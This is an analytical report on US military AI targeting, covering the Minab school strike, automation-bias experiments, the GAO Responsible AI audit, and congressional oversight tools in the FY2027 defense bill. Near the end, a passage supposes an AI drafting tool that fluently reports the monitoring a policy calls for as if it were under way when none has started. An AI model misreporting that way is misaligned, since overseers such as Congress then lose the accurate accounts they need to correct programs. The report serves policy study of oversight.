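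Commanders insisted that people stayed in charge. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," said Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, in a March 11 statement reproduced by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. DefenseScoop noted that he did not identify the systems his command was using. New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026) reports that he told a Pentagon briefing on April 16 that humans are "always in the loop". Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* reports that other commanders distinguish between using AI to support the process of finding and striking a target and letting AI control that process. These statements cover who made the decision, but not how long that person had or what was in the file.

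Many readers have looked for the answer in the pace of the strikes. IANS's *Over 1,700 targets struck in Iran, claims US* (2026) quotes a Pentagon fact sheet on the first 72 hours that lists "Targets Struck: Over 1,700". On average, American forces struck a target about every 2.5 minutes, but the pace was uneven. The Jerusalem Post (2026) gives Central Command's running totals as 900 after one day, 1,200 after two and 1,700 after three, or one target every 1.6 minutes on the first day and one every 4.8 on the second.

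These intervals don't show how long reviewers spent on each target, because teams can work in parallel. Fifty teams working around the clock could have kept the same pace while each spent about two hours on each of its targets. The time available also depends on the number of staff. Working around the clock, 20 people could have given each of the 1,700 targets 51 minutes of staff time, and 2,000 people could have given each 85 hours. The Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed targets, so these calculations are only illustrative.

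Much of the review may also have taken place long before the war. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the first day's attacks followed "months and in some cases years" of planning against those targets, according to IANS (2026). That is plausible for an air defense site or a naval base, but not for the mobile launchers that Central Command said its forces were hunting, because a crew can review a launcher's position only after finding it. Dividing the 1,700 targets into fixed and moving ones would show more clearly than the total how much time there was for human judgment.

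### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Years of planning had not ensured that anyone had checked the target recently. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults among the dead, according to Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Air Force Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 deaths in all, more than 100 of them children under twelve.

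The school building had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It was fenced off from the compound sometime between 2013 and 2016. According to Just Security, a recent image would have shown that the watchtowers were gone and that the site had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. The school also had a website.

The US Defense Intelligence Agency's target data still labeled the building as part of the base. According to The Decoder, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times report, an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. That tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. It is unclear whether anyone used target vetting, an optional US procedure that checks whether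 the intelligence behind a target is accurate.

Cohen also reports that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that the intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two of Cohen's sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays the same CNN reporting, says there were repeated warnings to verify the information again. If this is right, a minimum check existed, and senior commanders used their rank to skip it.

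American responsibility is well supported. By March 11 a preliminary inquiry had pointed to US forces, and The Washington Post (2026) confirmed this with a US official and a person familiar with the targeting. The explanation that old data caused the mistake has changed little since. In September, Khaama Press (2026), an Afghan news agency, relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon's internal investigation had found a series of failures, including outdated information that still classed the school as a Guards facility. *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, says officials knew within hours that the US military was responsible, while Cohen says analysts reached that conclusion within a week. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on such old intelligence showed that US forces had not taken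 all the feasible precautions that the law of war requires.

AI's role is much less clear. The New York Times reported that investigators examined whether an AI model or other data software was to blame, but there is no public finding that it was. On March 12, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether "a human [verified] the accuracy of this target", as quoted by Common Dreams. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans. They were closer to the events than most critics of AI, though some may also have wanted to protect a program they valued.

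On the public evidence, the school could have come straight from a target list that planners had kept for years, with no AI involved. Maven could also have taken the old entry from the database, ranked it highly and passed it on before anyone questioned it. Software could in principle have proposed the building by itself, but nothing published supports that. The second possibility is the hardest to rule out. It would also be the most awkward for the Pentagon, because the software would have worked as designed and still helped a bad record reach a missile crew sooner.

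Air Force Times cites figures published in 2024 in which Maven was correct about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. These figures measure object recognition in images, so they are of little help with Minab. Even a perfect recognition program would have confirmed only that a building stood at the location listed in the database.

Better software might have prevented the strike. Some targeting specialists want software that automatically compares target files with public services such as Google Maps and flags mismatched sites for a person to review. CSET studied ammunition supply and air sortie planning and found that the main obstacle to useful AI tools was access to scattered data, not writing the software. The 2019 note fits that finding. But commanders at Minab reportedly had warnings already, and another would help only if a named officer had to sign any file with an unresolved warning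 before it could go forward. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

Cooper's statement about final decisions can be true of Minab even if an officer approved the target from seven-year-old imagery, because that officer would still have made the final decision.

Congress returned to the subject on September 16. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) listed five witnesses for a House hearing, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a university ethics center and a governance institute, and none from the Pentagon. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control as AI shortens the time available to intervene, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may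 move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. That concern is reasonable for targeting in general, but outside experts could not say what an officer in Central Command's headquarters had seen on February 28. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, were still proposing questions for legislators to ask defense officials about AI targeting and the protections against civilian harm.

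There are also fewer staff who might carry out such protections. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon report on the department's center for protecting civilians. The center had let most of its employees go, abandoned a database of records, and was building an AI assistant to speed up its work. Nobody has shown that these cuts affected the decision at Minab.

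### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2024) reports the largest experiment on it in a military setting. In the experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, that was said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and they could change their answers.

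Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much. The effect leveled off among those who knew most. A one-day army course may therefore bring recruits to just the stage at which they trust the software too readily. This is an inference, because Horowitz and Kahn compared people with different backgrounds and did not test the same people before and after training.

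Colin Holbrook and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, found much stronger deference in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to classify one from memory and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot gave its opinion, which was chosen at random. When it disagreed with them, participants changed their answer in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level of chance. They could not look at the image again, so they had little besides memory to check the robot's opinion against. An analyst who can reopen the image is in a better position, if there is time to do so.

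Neither experiment used soldiers. West Point cadets did the same aircraft task in *What is Human in Judgment?* They followed wrong AI advice less often than young civilians but ignored correct advice about as often. Telling officers to be more suspicious of AI may therefore reduce how often they follow wrong advice but increase how often they ignore correct advice.

The cadets also relied more on an adviser they believed to be well tested. That is mostly good, but it suggests that users can become less watchful once an adviser has passed a review, which matters if the enemy or the terrain has changed since the tests.

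Field experience is consistent with the experiments. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the crews, attributed part of the problem to uncritical trust in the automation and to training that taught drills instead of judgment. Patriot crews had seconds to decide, whereas an analyst reviewing a building may have an hour. None of the experiments followed people approving real targets through a twelve-hour shift with more files waiting, so the size of the bias in a working headquarters is still unknown.

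### Signs that approval has become a formality

Boardman and McNeish use the term "nominal human control" for cases where a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy and lacks the time, understanding or power to change the result. They connect it with the "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for something she could not have prevented, as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash.

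A rejection rate near zero is a warning sign, but it can also mean the software is accurate. Suppose the software nominates 1,000 buildings as targets and officers reject five. If 995 of the nominations were correct, careful officers would reject five. If only 900 were correct, the officers have let at least 95 mistakes through. The commander can find out which is the case by having a second team examine a random sample without seeing the first team's decisions. The commander can also plant false files in the queue, with a safeguard that removes each one before it can reach a pilot. If officers approve ten of 40 planted files, they are probably missing about a quarter of the real errors too, or more if the planted ones are easier to spot.

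Short review times are easier to interpret than long ones. If a trained analyst needs at least three minutes to open the image, read its date and compare the site with the protected list, an officer who approves after 20 seconds has skipped some of that work. A long review time is much weaker evidence of a proper check, because the officer may have left the file open while doing something else. Requiring everyone to wait three minutes would therefore raise the recorded times without necessarily making the checks more thorough.

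The layout of the software can also influence the decision. Officers will refuse less often if approving takes one click and refusing requires a written explanation. They will also have trouble forming their own view if the screen shows the machine's answer first. For a sample of files, the staff could hide the recommendation until an officer has recorded a judgment. Unlike the Israeli army's "complete match", agreement between the officer and the machine would then be evidence that both were right.

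Approval figures do not cover anything the software filtered out earlier. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* illustrates this with a fictional attack in which algorithms scan satellite images for unusual activity and flag twelve sites, one of them a disused community center with unmarked trucks outside. An officer who picks carefully among the twelve has still accepted the software's criteria for what counts as unusual. Analysts would have to check some sites the software did not flag to find out whether the list was any good.

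When these signs appear, a commander can add reviewers, reduce the number of nominations or strike fewer targets. Each option has military drawbacks in a war, and the commander may have good reasons to reject all three. If the commander does reject them, the minister needs to know that the condition requiring a person to decide on every strike no longer holds in practice, and must either enforce or withdraw it.

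## Checking that the rules are followed, inside the ministry and from the legislature

If officers at a headquarters approve each file in twenty seconds, their commander may not notice and the headquarters may not tell the minister, so somebody outside the unit has to check the records. In the United States, that can be an office inside the Pentagon or a body that works for Congress, such as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch. The GAO spent two years examining whether the Pentagon follows its own guidance on AI, and published *Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD* (2026) on October 14.

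### Six tenets and 64 tasks

In February 2020 the secretary of defense adopted five ethical principles: military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. These principles are too general to audit a project against, so in May 2021 the deputy secretary set six priorities for putting them into practice, called the Responsible AI tenets. The last column below applies the tenets to the invented launcher aid.

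| Tenet | What it asks for | What an auditor could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Offices and procedures that oversee AI and hold people to account | A named body that has seen the error rates |
| Warfighter trust | Training, testing and real-time monitoring | Records of false alarms since the unit received the software |
| Product and acquisition lifecycle | Risk management from design to use | A list of known risks, revised after each update |
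| Requirements validation | Responsible AI conditions in formal requirements | A written limit on false alarms |
| Responsible AI ecosystem | Cooperation with other agencies, universities, firms and allies | Test results in a form an ally can use |
| AI workforce | Enough people with the right training | Officers who know what the software's score means |

The Pentagon's 2022 pathway divided this work into 64 "lines of effort" and assigned each to an office. The CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, writes the guidance, while the armed services and defense agencies carry it out and find the staff. In April 2026, nearly four years later, the CDAO's records still listed 29 of the 64 (45%) as incomplete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). That count is a poor measure of how much work remains, because it gives choosing someone to lead the effort, one of the first tasks finished,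 the same weight as building a set of testing tools.

The tenets are also less binding than their place in Pentagon documents suggests. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told NPR that they come from a memo, not a department instruction, though people who build AI for the Pentagon understand them to be important. Their meaning has also shifted since Hegseth wrote in his January 2026 strategy that Responsible AI should use models free of supplier policies that might limit lawful military uses. A program manager could now cite Responsible AI to drop a supplier's restriction, while an auditor using the 2021 memo could fault the same project for having too few safeguards.

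Responsibility for the guidance has also moved. According to GAO, the CDAO has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering since August 2025, rather than to the deputy secretary of defense. The CDAO had always both promoted AI and overseen its responsible use, so the conflict between those jobs predates this change. But an official who wants to slow a project must now persuade one more superior before the question reaches the deputy secretary.

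### What ten projects can show

GAO surveyed ten Pentagon components: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, three defense agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Each answered questions about one AI project, and the projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) and Bot Mutiny report the main answers.

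| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Requirements that match the tenets | Four said their project had none |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it, three did not know |
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some, four had not |
| Oversight bodies set out in guidance | Nine had created them or begun to |
| Oversight activities set out in guidance | Seven had taken steps |

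The answer about requirements is the most worrying, because engineers build to the requirement and testers check against it. If a tenet is left out of the requirement, applying it depends on somebody remembering it. Still, a team might have written a strict limit on false alarms without connecting it to a Pentagon memo. An auditor would have to read the requirement to distinguish that team from one that set no limit.

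Czyz told NPR that some projects were at an early stage, which may explain why the three did not know about monitoring. Not knowing would be harder to excuse for software already in a combat unit, where crews would discover a drop in performance by missing launchers.

Every targeting aid makes errors, so a team that has found some has probably looked for them. The six projects with identified risks should therefore not be counted as the bad ones. The four that reported none may have safer products, such as software for sorting documents, or may not have tested under realistic conditions.

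Ten projects are too few to show how common any of this is across the department. The CDAO counted 378 AI uses there in February 2026 and thought the real number was probably higher. GAO did not choose its ten projects at random, and it warned against applying the results to the whole department. Even with a random sample, a result of four in ten would give a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 74% for the true share.

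The survey disproves the claim that the tenets reach every project, since one counterexample is enough. It also identified specific problems that can be fixed. The Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, where much of the targeting software presumably runs. The Air Force said that suppliers' proprietary models came with too little information about their data and algorithms.

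The survey's timing also limits the findings. The components answered between June 12 and August 14, 2025, although GAO updated its project summaries through March 2026. Hegseth issued his strategy five months after the survey closed, so neither critics nor the Pentagon's leaders can use the answers as evidence of the strategy's effects.

### A council without meetings and a division without staff

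The department has a Responsible AI Working Council, where officials from different components can compare problems. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which CDAO officials blamed on competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four components told GAO that the council could have helped with difficulties they had during those months. The Joint Staff, for instance, had trouble coordinating its part of the 2022 plan, and the Air Force struggled to learn how others had set up their oversight. The council still has no charter defining roles and how often it meets.

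Staffing looks harder to fix than the missing charter. A 2023 memo authorized ten Responsible AI posts, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 the CDAO had filled three, or one person for every 126 known AI uses. They advise and train rather than inspect each project, so the ratio overstates the shortage, but officials told GAO that they lacked access to such expertise.

GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both in an email. But CDAO officials had told the auditors that the office was unlikely to fill the vacancies or add staff while it restructured. A GAO representative told NPR that the Pentagon had made neither change by October 22, only eight days after publication.

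An earlier recommendation gives a better idea of what follows when the Pentagon agrees with GAO. GAO had advised it to define its AI workforce, without which nobody can say how many trained people it needs. The Pentagon partly agreed and, in August 2024, produced a plan to label the relevant jobs by September 2026. As of September 2025, GAO had received no further information. GAO cannot order a department to act, so in the October report it asked Congress to consider directing the Pentagon to carry out GAO's earlier advice on the workforce and on collaboration.

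### The other inspectors inside the Pentagon

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it distrusted the services' tests of weapons they wanted to buy. The director oversees tests under realistic conditions and reports to the secretary and to Congress. A major weapon program normally cannot go into full production until the director has reported on it.

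In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office to 46 people, about half its earlier size, saying it duplicated work done elsewhere. For 2027 the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Some of the work surely was duplicated, but a second opinion always repeats part of the first. AI also adds to the office's work, because a recognition model changes every few weeks, while a missile may keep the same software for years.

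Military lawyers review weapons and advise commanders on targets. Title 10 forbids Pentagon officials to interfere with the independent legal advice of the services' top lawyers. It did not prevent the dismissals of top lawyers in February 2025, because replacing a lawyer is legally different from telling one what to advise. Their successors have the same protection but know that their predecessors were dismissed. In September 2025 Hegseth approved lending up to 600 military lawyers to the Justice Department as temporary immigration judges. While lawyers are hearing immigration cases, they are not available to check whether a targeting program has spread to a use that nobody reviewed.

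The department's inspector general investigates waste and misconduct, and can also examine whether an office is doing its job. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025) examined how the CDAO governs AI and found that it was late with both its AI policy and a plan for carrying out the department's AI strategy. According to a DoD OIG statement, the delays left other offices unsure what the CDAO was responsible for and made it unclear where its authority ended and the chief information officer's began. GAO's 2026 findings about the missing charter and unfinished tasks suggest that some of this confusion lasted.

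President Trump dismissed the inspector general, Robert Storch, in January 2025, along with more than a dozen counterparts in other departments. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals had broken the law, which requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons, but did not reinstate the inspectors. The same month, Hegseth told generals and admirals that he would end anonymous complaints to inspectors general. An analyst who sees colleagues approving targets without reviewing them might want to complain anonymously, particularly if the officer who evaluates her set the pace of approvals.

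Congress wrote the Pentagon's center for protecting civilians into law in 2022, but The Intercept reports that the center has still lost most of its employees. A statute can require an office to exist, but the office also needs a minimum staff or specific duties that somebody can check. The loss affects AI because these employees would notice when several mistaken strikes had the same cause. A single bombed bus looks like an accident, but if records from four provinces show the same recognition model labeling buses as launchers, the department can repair the fault.

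All these offices answer in some way to the secretary or the president, whose policies they may have to criticize. They can still be useful. For example, the inspector general's office published a critical evaluation of the CDAO, and the CDAO agreed to act on it. But leaders can shrink an office they find inconvenient, so the legislature needs its own ways to find out what is happening.

### What a legislature can do

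A statutory limit is the firmest tool and works best for acts that are easy to define. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal 2027 would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to start "the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". There is little room for legal dispute over whether a missile has been launched. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a wider ban that also covered choosing nuclear targets, but the committee left that part out, according to the Arms Control Association. Under the committee's text, a person would have to make the decision to launch but could choose from a list of targets that software drew up.

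Congress can also forbid spending money for particular purposes. In 2023 Senator Ed Markey and three House members, one of them a Republican, proposed barring the use of federal funds to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that is not under meaningful human control. Officials take such conditions seriously because knowingly spending money that Congress has not made available can be a crime. Such conditions are less effective for software the Pentagon already has. If the launcher aid is on a drone crew's computer under an existing license, using it over a town for the first time costs almost nothing, so Congress has no payment to block. In such cases Congress can withhold part of an office's budget until the office takes some other step, such as delivering an overdue report.

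A duty to notify Congress leaves the decision with the executive but makes it harder to hide. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 defense act requires that Congress be notified of waivers of the senior review that Directive 3000.09 imposes on some autonomous weapons. Members can then ask why the need was urgent and when it will end. Congress would get no waiver notices if the secretary rewrote the directive so that nobody needed a waiver, but an earlier act requires the Pentagon to tell the defense committees within 30 days when it changes the directive. So if the Pentagon has signed but not published the revision that Trump ordered in June 2026, the committees should still hear of it.

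Congress can require reports to get information that the department would not volunteer. The fiscal 2025 act requires an annual report to the defense committees, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Members should be able to learn from it how often senior review happens, a question outsiders have been asking for years. A committee can ask narrower questions by putting an instruction in the report that accompanies a bill. In one such instruction, the House Armed Services Committee asks the secretary for a briefing on the Pentagon's use of open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run. These instructions are not law, but departments usually follow them because the same committee will write next year's bill.

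Congress can go further and tell the department to make a policy where it has none. The fiscal 2026 act contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, many of them meant to speed its adoption, according to the Institute for Law & AI. One required a standard way to assess the AI models the Pentagon already uses. Another created a committee of senior officials to prepare for systems more advanced than any that exist, including artificial general intelligence, which could match people at any mental task. The committee's task is "formulating a proactive policy" on evaluating, adopting and governing such systems (DefenseScoop, 2025). The executive decides the policy's content, so a vague policy would satisfy the law as well as a strict one unless members of Congress read it and object.

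Hearings are quicker than reports, and witnesses have to answer follow-up questions, but a hearing's value depends on who testifies. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission cannot issue subpoenas, and its September witness list included no Pentagon official. The armed services committees can issue them, but only if a majority agrees, and members of the president's party may not want to embarrass the secretary. A closed hearing would let an officer explain what was on the screen before the strike on the school in Minab, but voters would not hear the explanation.

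An audit goes deeper than a hearing because GAO's staff can spend months on a subject and have a legal right to agency records. But it is also slow, and fourteen months passed between the last survey answers and publication. A unit that met Hegseth's target of using new models within 30 days could have changed models several times in that period. GAO could shorten the gap by publishing short updates on a fixed set of questions, such as how many projects have a monitoring plan, and using its longer reports to explain the answers.

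The legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe has proposed requiring prior approval for military AI, which would make the executive wait until Congress agrees. If the executive only has to give notice, it can go ahead unless Congress stops it, which may take two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. Germany, a democracy with a capable army, already requires its parliament to approve armed missions abroad in advance.

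The US Constitution limits how Congress could write such a rule. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot give one house alone the power to overturn an executive decision. So a committee could not keep a formal right to approve each drone. But Congress could ban a category of weapon by statute and later lift the ban with another statute, passed by both houses and signed by the president.

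The category would have to be fairly broad, because Congress could not vote on each of 378 uses, let alone each update. It might approve the drones that hunt launcher trucks for use against military vehicles in open country for three years, provided that the rate of mistaken attacks in tests stayed below a stated limit. The executive could then change the software freely within those terms. The main danger is that Congress would fail to vote. If a dispute between two committees over an unrelated base closure held up a useful weapon, troops would have to fight without it. An emergency exception with a short time limit would reduce that danger, although presidents would be tempted to use it often.

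### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

Congress puts most of these tools into law through the annual defense act, because it rarely fails to pass that act. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) and its House counterpart each write a version, and negotiators then combine them. In 2026 the Senate committee proposed the most detailed rules on autonomous weapons that either chamber had put into a defense bill.

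The committee finished its draft on June 10. Its AI rules largely followed a bill that Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons had introduced two days earlier. The Republican majority accepted the rules as part of the main text, which suggests that some limits on military AI have bipartisan support. The committee also largely endorsed the Pentagon's move toward lethal autonomous systems and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

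Under the draft, personnel would have to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase already in Directive 3000.09. The committee tried to make the phrase more specific. An operator must be able to supervise a system and to intervene or end the attack. The system must have a fail-safe that allows manual control, give its controllers enough data to monitor it, and record how it selected its targets. The draft would also put the directive's review process into statute, so that a defense secretary could no longer drop it unilaterally.

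This rule would cause arguments over the launcher-hunting drones, because nobody can take manual control of them once the enemy jams the radio link. An Army lawyer could argue that a forty-minute timer meets the rule because it ends the attack without a person. An opponent would reply that a timer is not manual control. If Congress wants to allow weapons that work under jamming, as the committee's enthusiasm for autonomy implies, it should specify which limits can substitute for an operator who has lost contact.

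The rule on records looks the most useful. Investigators have had to ask whether software had any part in selecting the school in Minab. They could find out quickly from a saved record of what the software proposed and which data it used, provided that the rule covers systems that recommend targets as well as weapons that attack them. The committee also wanted a central store of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Airlines learn a good deal from near misses, which are more common than crashes and leave witnesses who can report what happened. Without a central store, nobody outside the unit would have a record of a drone that dived at a bus and turned away at the last second.

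Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat and former Navy pilot, added the provision that comes closest to addressing who is in charge. It is meant to keep people in authority over the use of lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. The committee's text requires systems to be designed and used so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over force. That wording makes it clearer who is to blame than who decides. A commander may be responsible for a strike that nobody considered, so the requirements for supervision and intervention matter more in practice than the phrase about responsibility.

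The draft was weaker on surveillance and testing. Its protections for Americans against AI surveillance were less specific than those other Democratic senators had proposed, and they left open the question that Anthropic had tried to settle by contract. The draft also gave two bodies responsibility for testing. The operational test office was to make sure that systems work against an enemy who adapts, although the Pentagon wanted to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The commander of a proposed robotics command would be the main operational test authority for robotic and autonomous systems, according to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk. That commander would also be in charge of preparing forces to use those systems, a conflict of interest similar to the one AutoWarCom could face as a buyer.

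The House passed its own bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The House Armed Services Committee's one-page summary, *FY27 NDAA*, promises faster work on autonomous systems and mentions no limits on AI, though a promotional summary is weak evidence of what the bill leaves out. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) interpreted both versions as attempts by lawmakers to check the Pentagon's power over policy after disputes over the war with Iran and the dismissal of senior officers. Outside groups kept pressing Congress in the autumn. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, called for strong safeguards in the final bill.

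On December 8, 2026, Roger Wicker, the Senate committee's Republican chairman, and Reed, its senior Democrat, released a negotiated text that draws on the committee's draft and the House bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has several sections on autonomy, AI and testing in its first two titles, which cover procurement and research.

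| Section | Subject, according to its heading |
|---|---|
| 113 | Standards for networked, autonomous weapons that protect against small drones |
| 212 | Deputy directors of the operational test office, and availability of its annual reports |
| 217 | A store of test and evaluation material, and regional test hubs |
| 218 | Changes to an alternative testing route for selected programs |
| 226 | Requirements for autonomy in uncrewed surface vessels |
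| 234 | A trial of automated data security tools for AI systems |
| 241 | A plan and report on drone-centered reconnaissance units and autonomous capabilities |

The negotiators still paid attention to the operational test office and included a separate provision on its annual reports. Those reports are among the few places where outsiders can read that a weapon performed badly. The alternative testing route in section 218 could help software that changes every few weeks, or it could let a program avoid a hard test, depending on who chooses the route and what evidence it requires.

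No heading in the procurement and research titles refers to human judgment over force, a store of AI failures or nuclear launch. Section 217's store is for test material, whereas the Senate committee wanted a record of failures in use. But Congress often places rules on the conduct of the forces much later in a defense act, as it did with section 1061 a year earlier, so these headings don't show whether the Senate's main AI rules and Kelly's provision survived. Narrower measures on particular vehicles, tests and data clearly did survive in the two titles.

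The text was still a bill on the day of its release. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) said the two chambers had released versions that did not yet fully agree. Both chambers had to pass the same version, and the president had to sign it. It will probably become law, since this would be the 66th annual defense act by the Senate Armed Services Committee's count. Until then, the Pentagon's duties on AI come from earlier acts and from policies that its own leaders can change.

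### The executive's objections

Presidents and defense secretaries of both parties have resisted detailed oversight, and some of their reasons are good, the most familiar being secrecy. If Congress published the launcher aid's error rates, an enemy could learn which camouflage works. But members of the defense committees already receive classified reports on submarines and nuclear weapons, and a report on AI can have a classified annex. The public version could state how many systems went through senior review, how many got a waiver and how many had a monitoring plan, since those figures wouldn't help an enemy avoid detection.

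Secrecy weakens legislative oversight. A member who learns from classified material that a program is unreliable cannot explain to voters a vote against it, and few members have enough cleared staff to work through the technical evidence. The committees should therefore ask for the secret details but not let the department classify the basic totals.

The complaint about delay applies to some rules more than others. Congress took six months to get from the Senate committee's draft to a negotiated text. AI companies released several new models in that time, so an error rate written into a statute could soon be out of date. A duty to keep records of how software selects targets does not go out of date in the same way. Congress can write such duties into law and leave the numbers to a minister, who can change them in a day.

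Most oversight also causes no delay. A unit can keep using the software while officials send a notice, conduct an audit or hold a hearing. Oversight does take staff time, because the engineer who has to fill in a questionnaire for Congress may be the one who was going to retest the model. Lawmakers could reduce that burden by dropping reports that nobody reads and asking for records the program already keeps.

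The Constitution makes the president commander in chief, and hardly anyone thinks Congress could direct a particular attack. But the Constitution also gives Congress the power to raise and fund armies and to make rules for "the Government and Regulation" of the forces. That power easily covers a rule that every autonomous weapon must record its targeting, but Congress would almost certainly go too far if it required a congressional vote before drones attack the launchers in a particular valley.

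The hard cases are in between, such as a law requiring a person to approve every strike. Its supporters would call it a rule about equipment and procedure, like a safety standard for rifles. A president could answer that in a war with constant jamming, the law would determine which attacks are possible. The usual guide is Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in the 1952 steel seizure case, where he wrote that presidential power is at its lowest when the president acts against the will of Congress. That favors Congress but does not guarantee it would win, and judges often avoid such disputes. A president may also sign a bill but announce that some sections will not be allowed to interfere with command of the forces. Congress would then need records and witnesses to find out whether its rule had any effect.

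### When software drafts the report

The Pentagon now uses AI to draft some of its reports to Congress. Lawmakers demand hundreds of reports each year, and much of the work is collecting facts from different offices and putting them in the required order. If a language model cuts that work from weeks to days, Congress might get overdue reports sooner and engineers might spend less time on them.

A model may report what the policy requires as if it were already happening. Suppose a committee asks whether a targeting program monitors its software after deployment. The files contain a directive that calls for monitoring and a plan to do it, but no monitoring records, because nobody has started. A model could easily state confidently from those files that the program monitors its software continuously. In GAO's survey, three components answered that they did not know, which was more useful to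 Congress than a fluent paragraph would have been. A drafting tool that tries to fill every gap might remove that answer.

An official still has to sign the report, but a polished AI draft makes automation bias more likely, and the official may be several levels above anybody who knows the program. Congress could require the report to cite a record for each factual claim and name the person who checked it. The claim "monitored continuously," for example, would need a dated log. Committee staff, who may well be using AI to summarize the reports, could ask to see the records for a few claims in each one.

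## Keeping civilian control when AI advises leaders and replaces soldiers

AI could weaken civilian control of the military even if no officer ever disobeys an order. Software may have produced much of the analysis a prime minister uses to decide whether to go to war. A committee that receives a misleading report can call back the official who signed it, but a prime minister making that decision may get no second chance. Armed forces also depend on commercial AI in operations and expect machines to take over more of what soldiers do.

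### Advice that is hard to argue with

In 2003 General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, told senators that stabilizing Iraq would take "several hundred thousand soldiers". Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld and his deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, dismissed the figure, and Shinseki had little but experience to support it. Echevarria (2020), in *The New Unequal Dialogue*, expects a future general in that position to bring an AI analysis of past campaigns and war games. Politicians would still make the final decision, but they would overrule officers less often, because a leader who rejects such advice and turns out to be wrong will get the blame. Cohen's "unequal dialogue" between politicians and officers would become more equal, or even favor the officers.

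Risa Brooks argues in War on the Rocks' *Technology and Future War Will Test U.S. Civil-Military Relations* that AI widens the knowledge gap between officers and civilians when nobody can explain why the software gave a particular answer. Brooks gives the example of the 2016 match between Google's AlphaGo program and the Go champion Lee Sedol. One of the program's moves was so strange that Lee left the room to think about it, and AlphaGo won that game. A minister who receives an equally strange recommendation can accept it on faith or ignore it, but neither response does much to check the software's advice.

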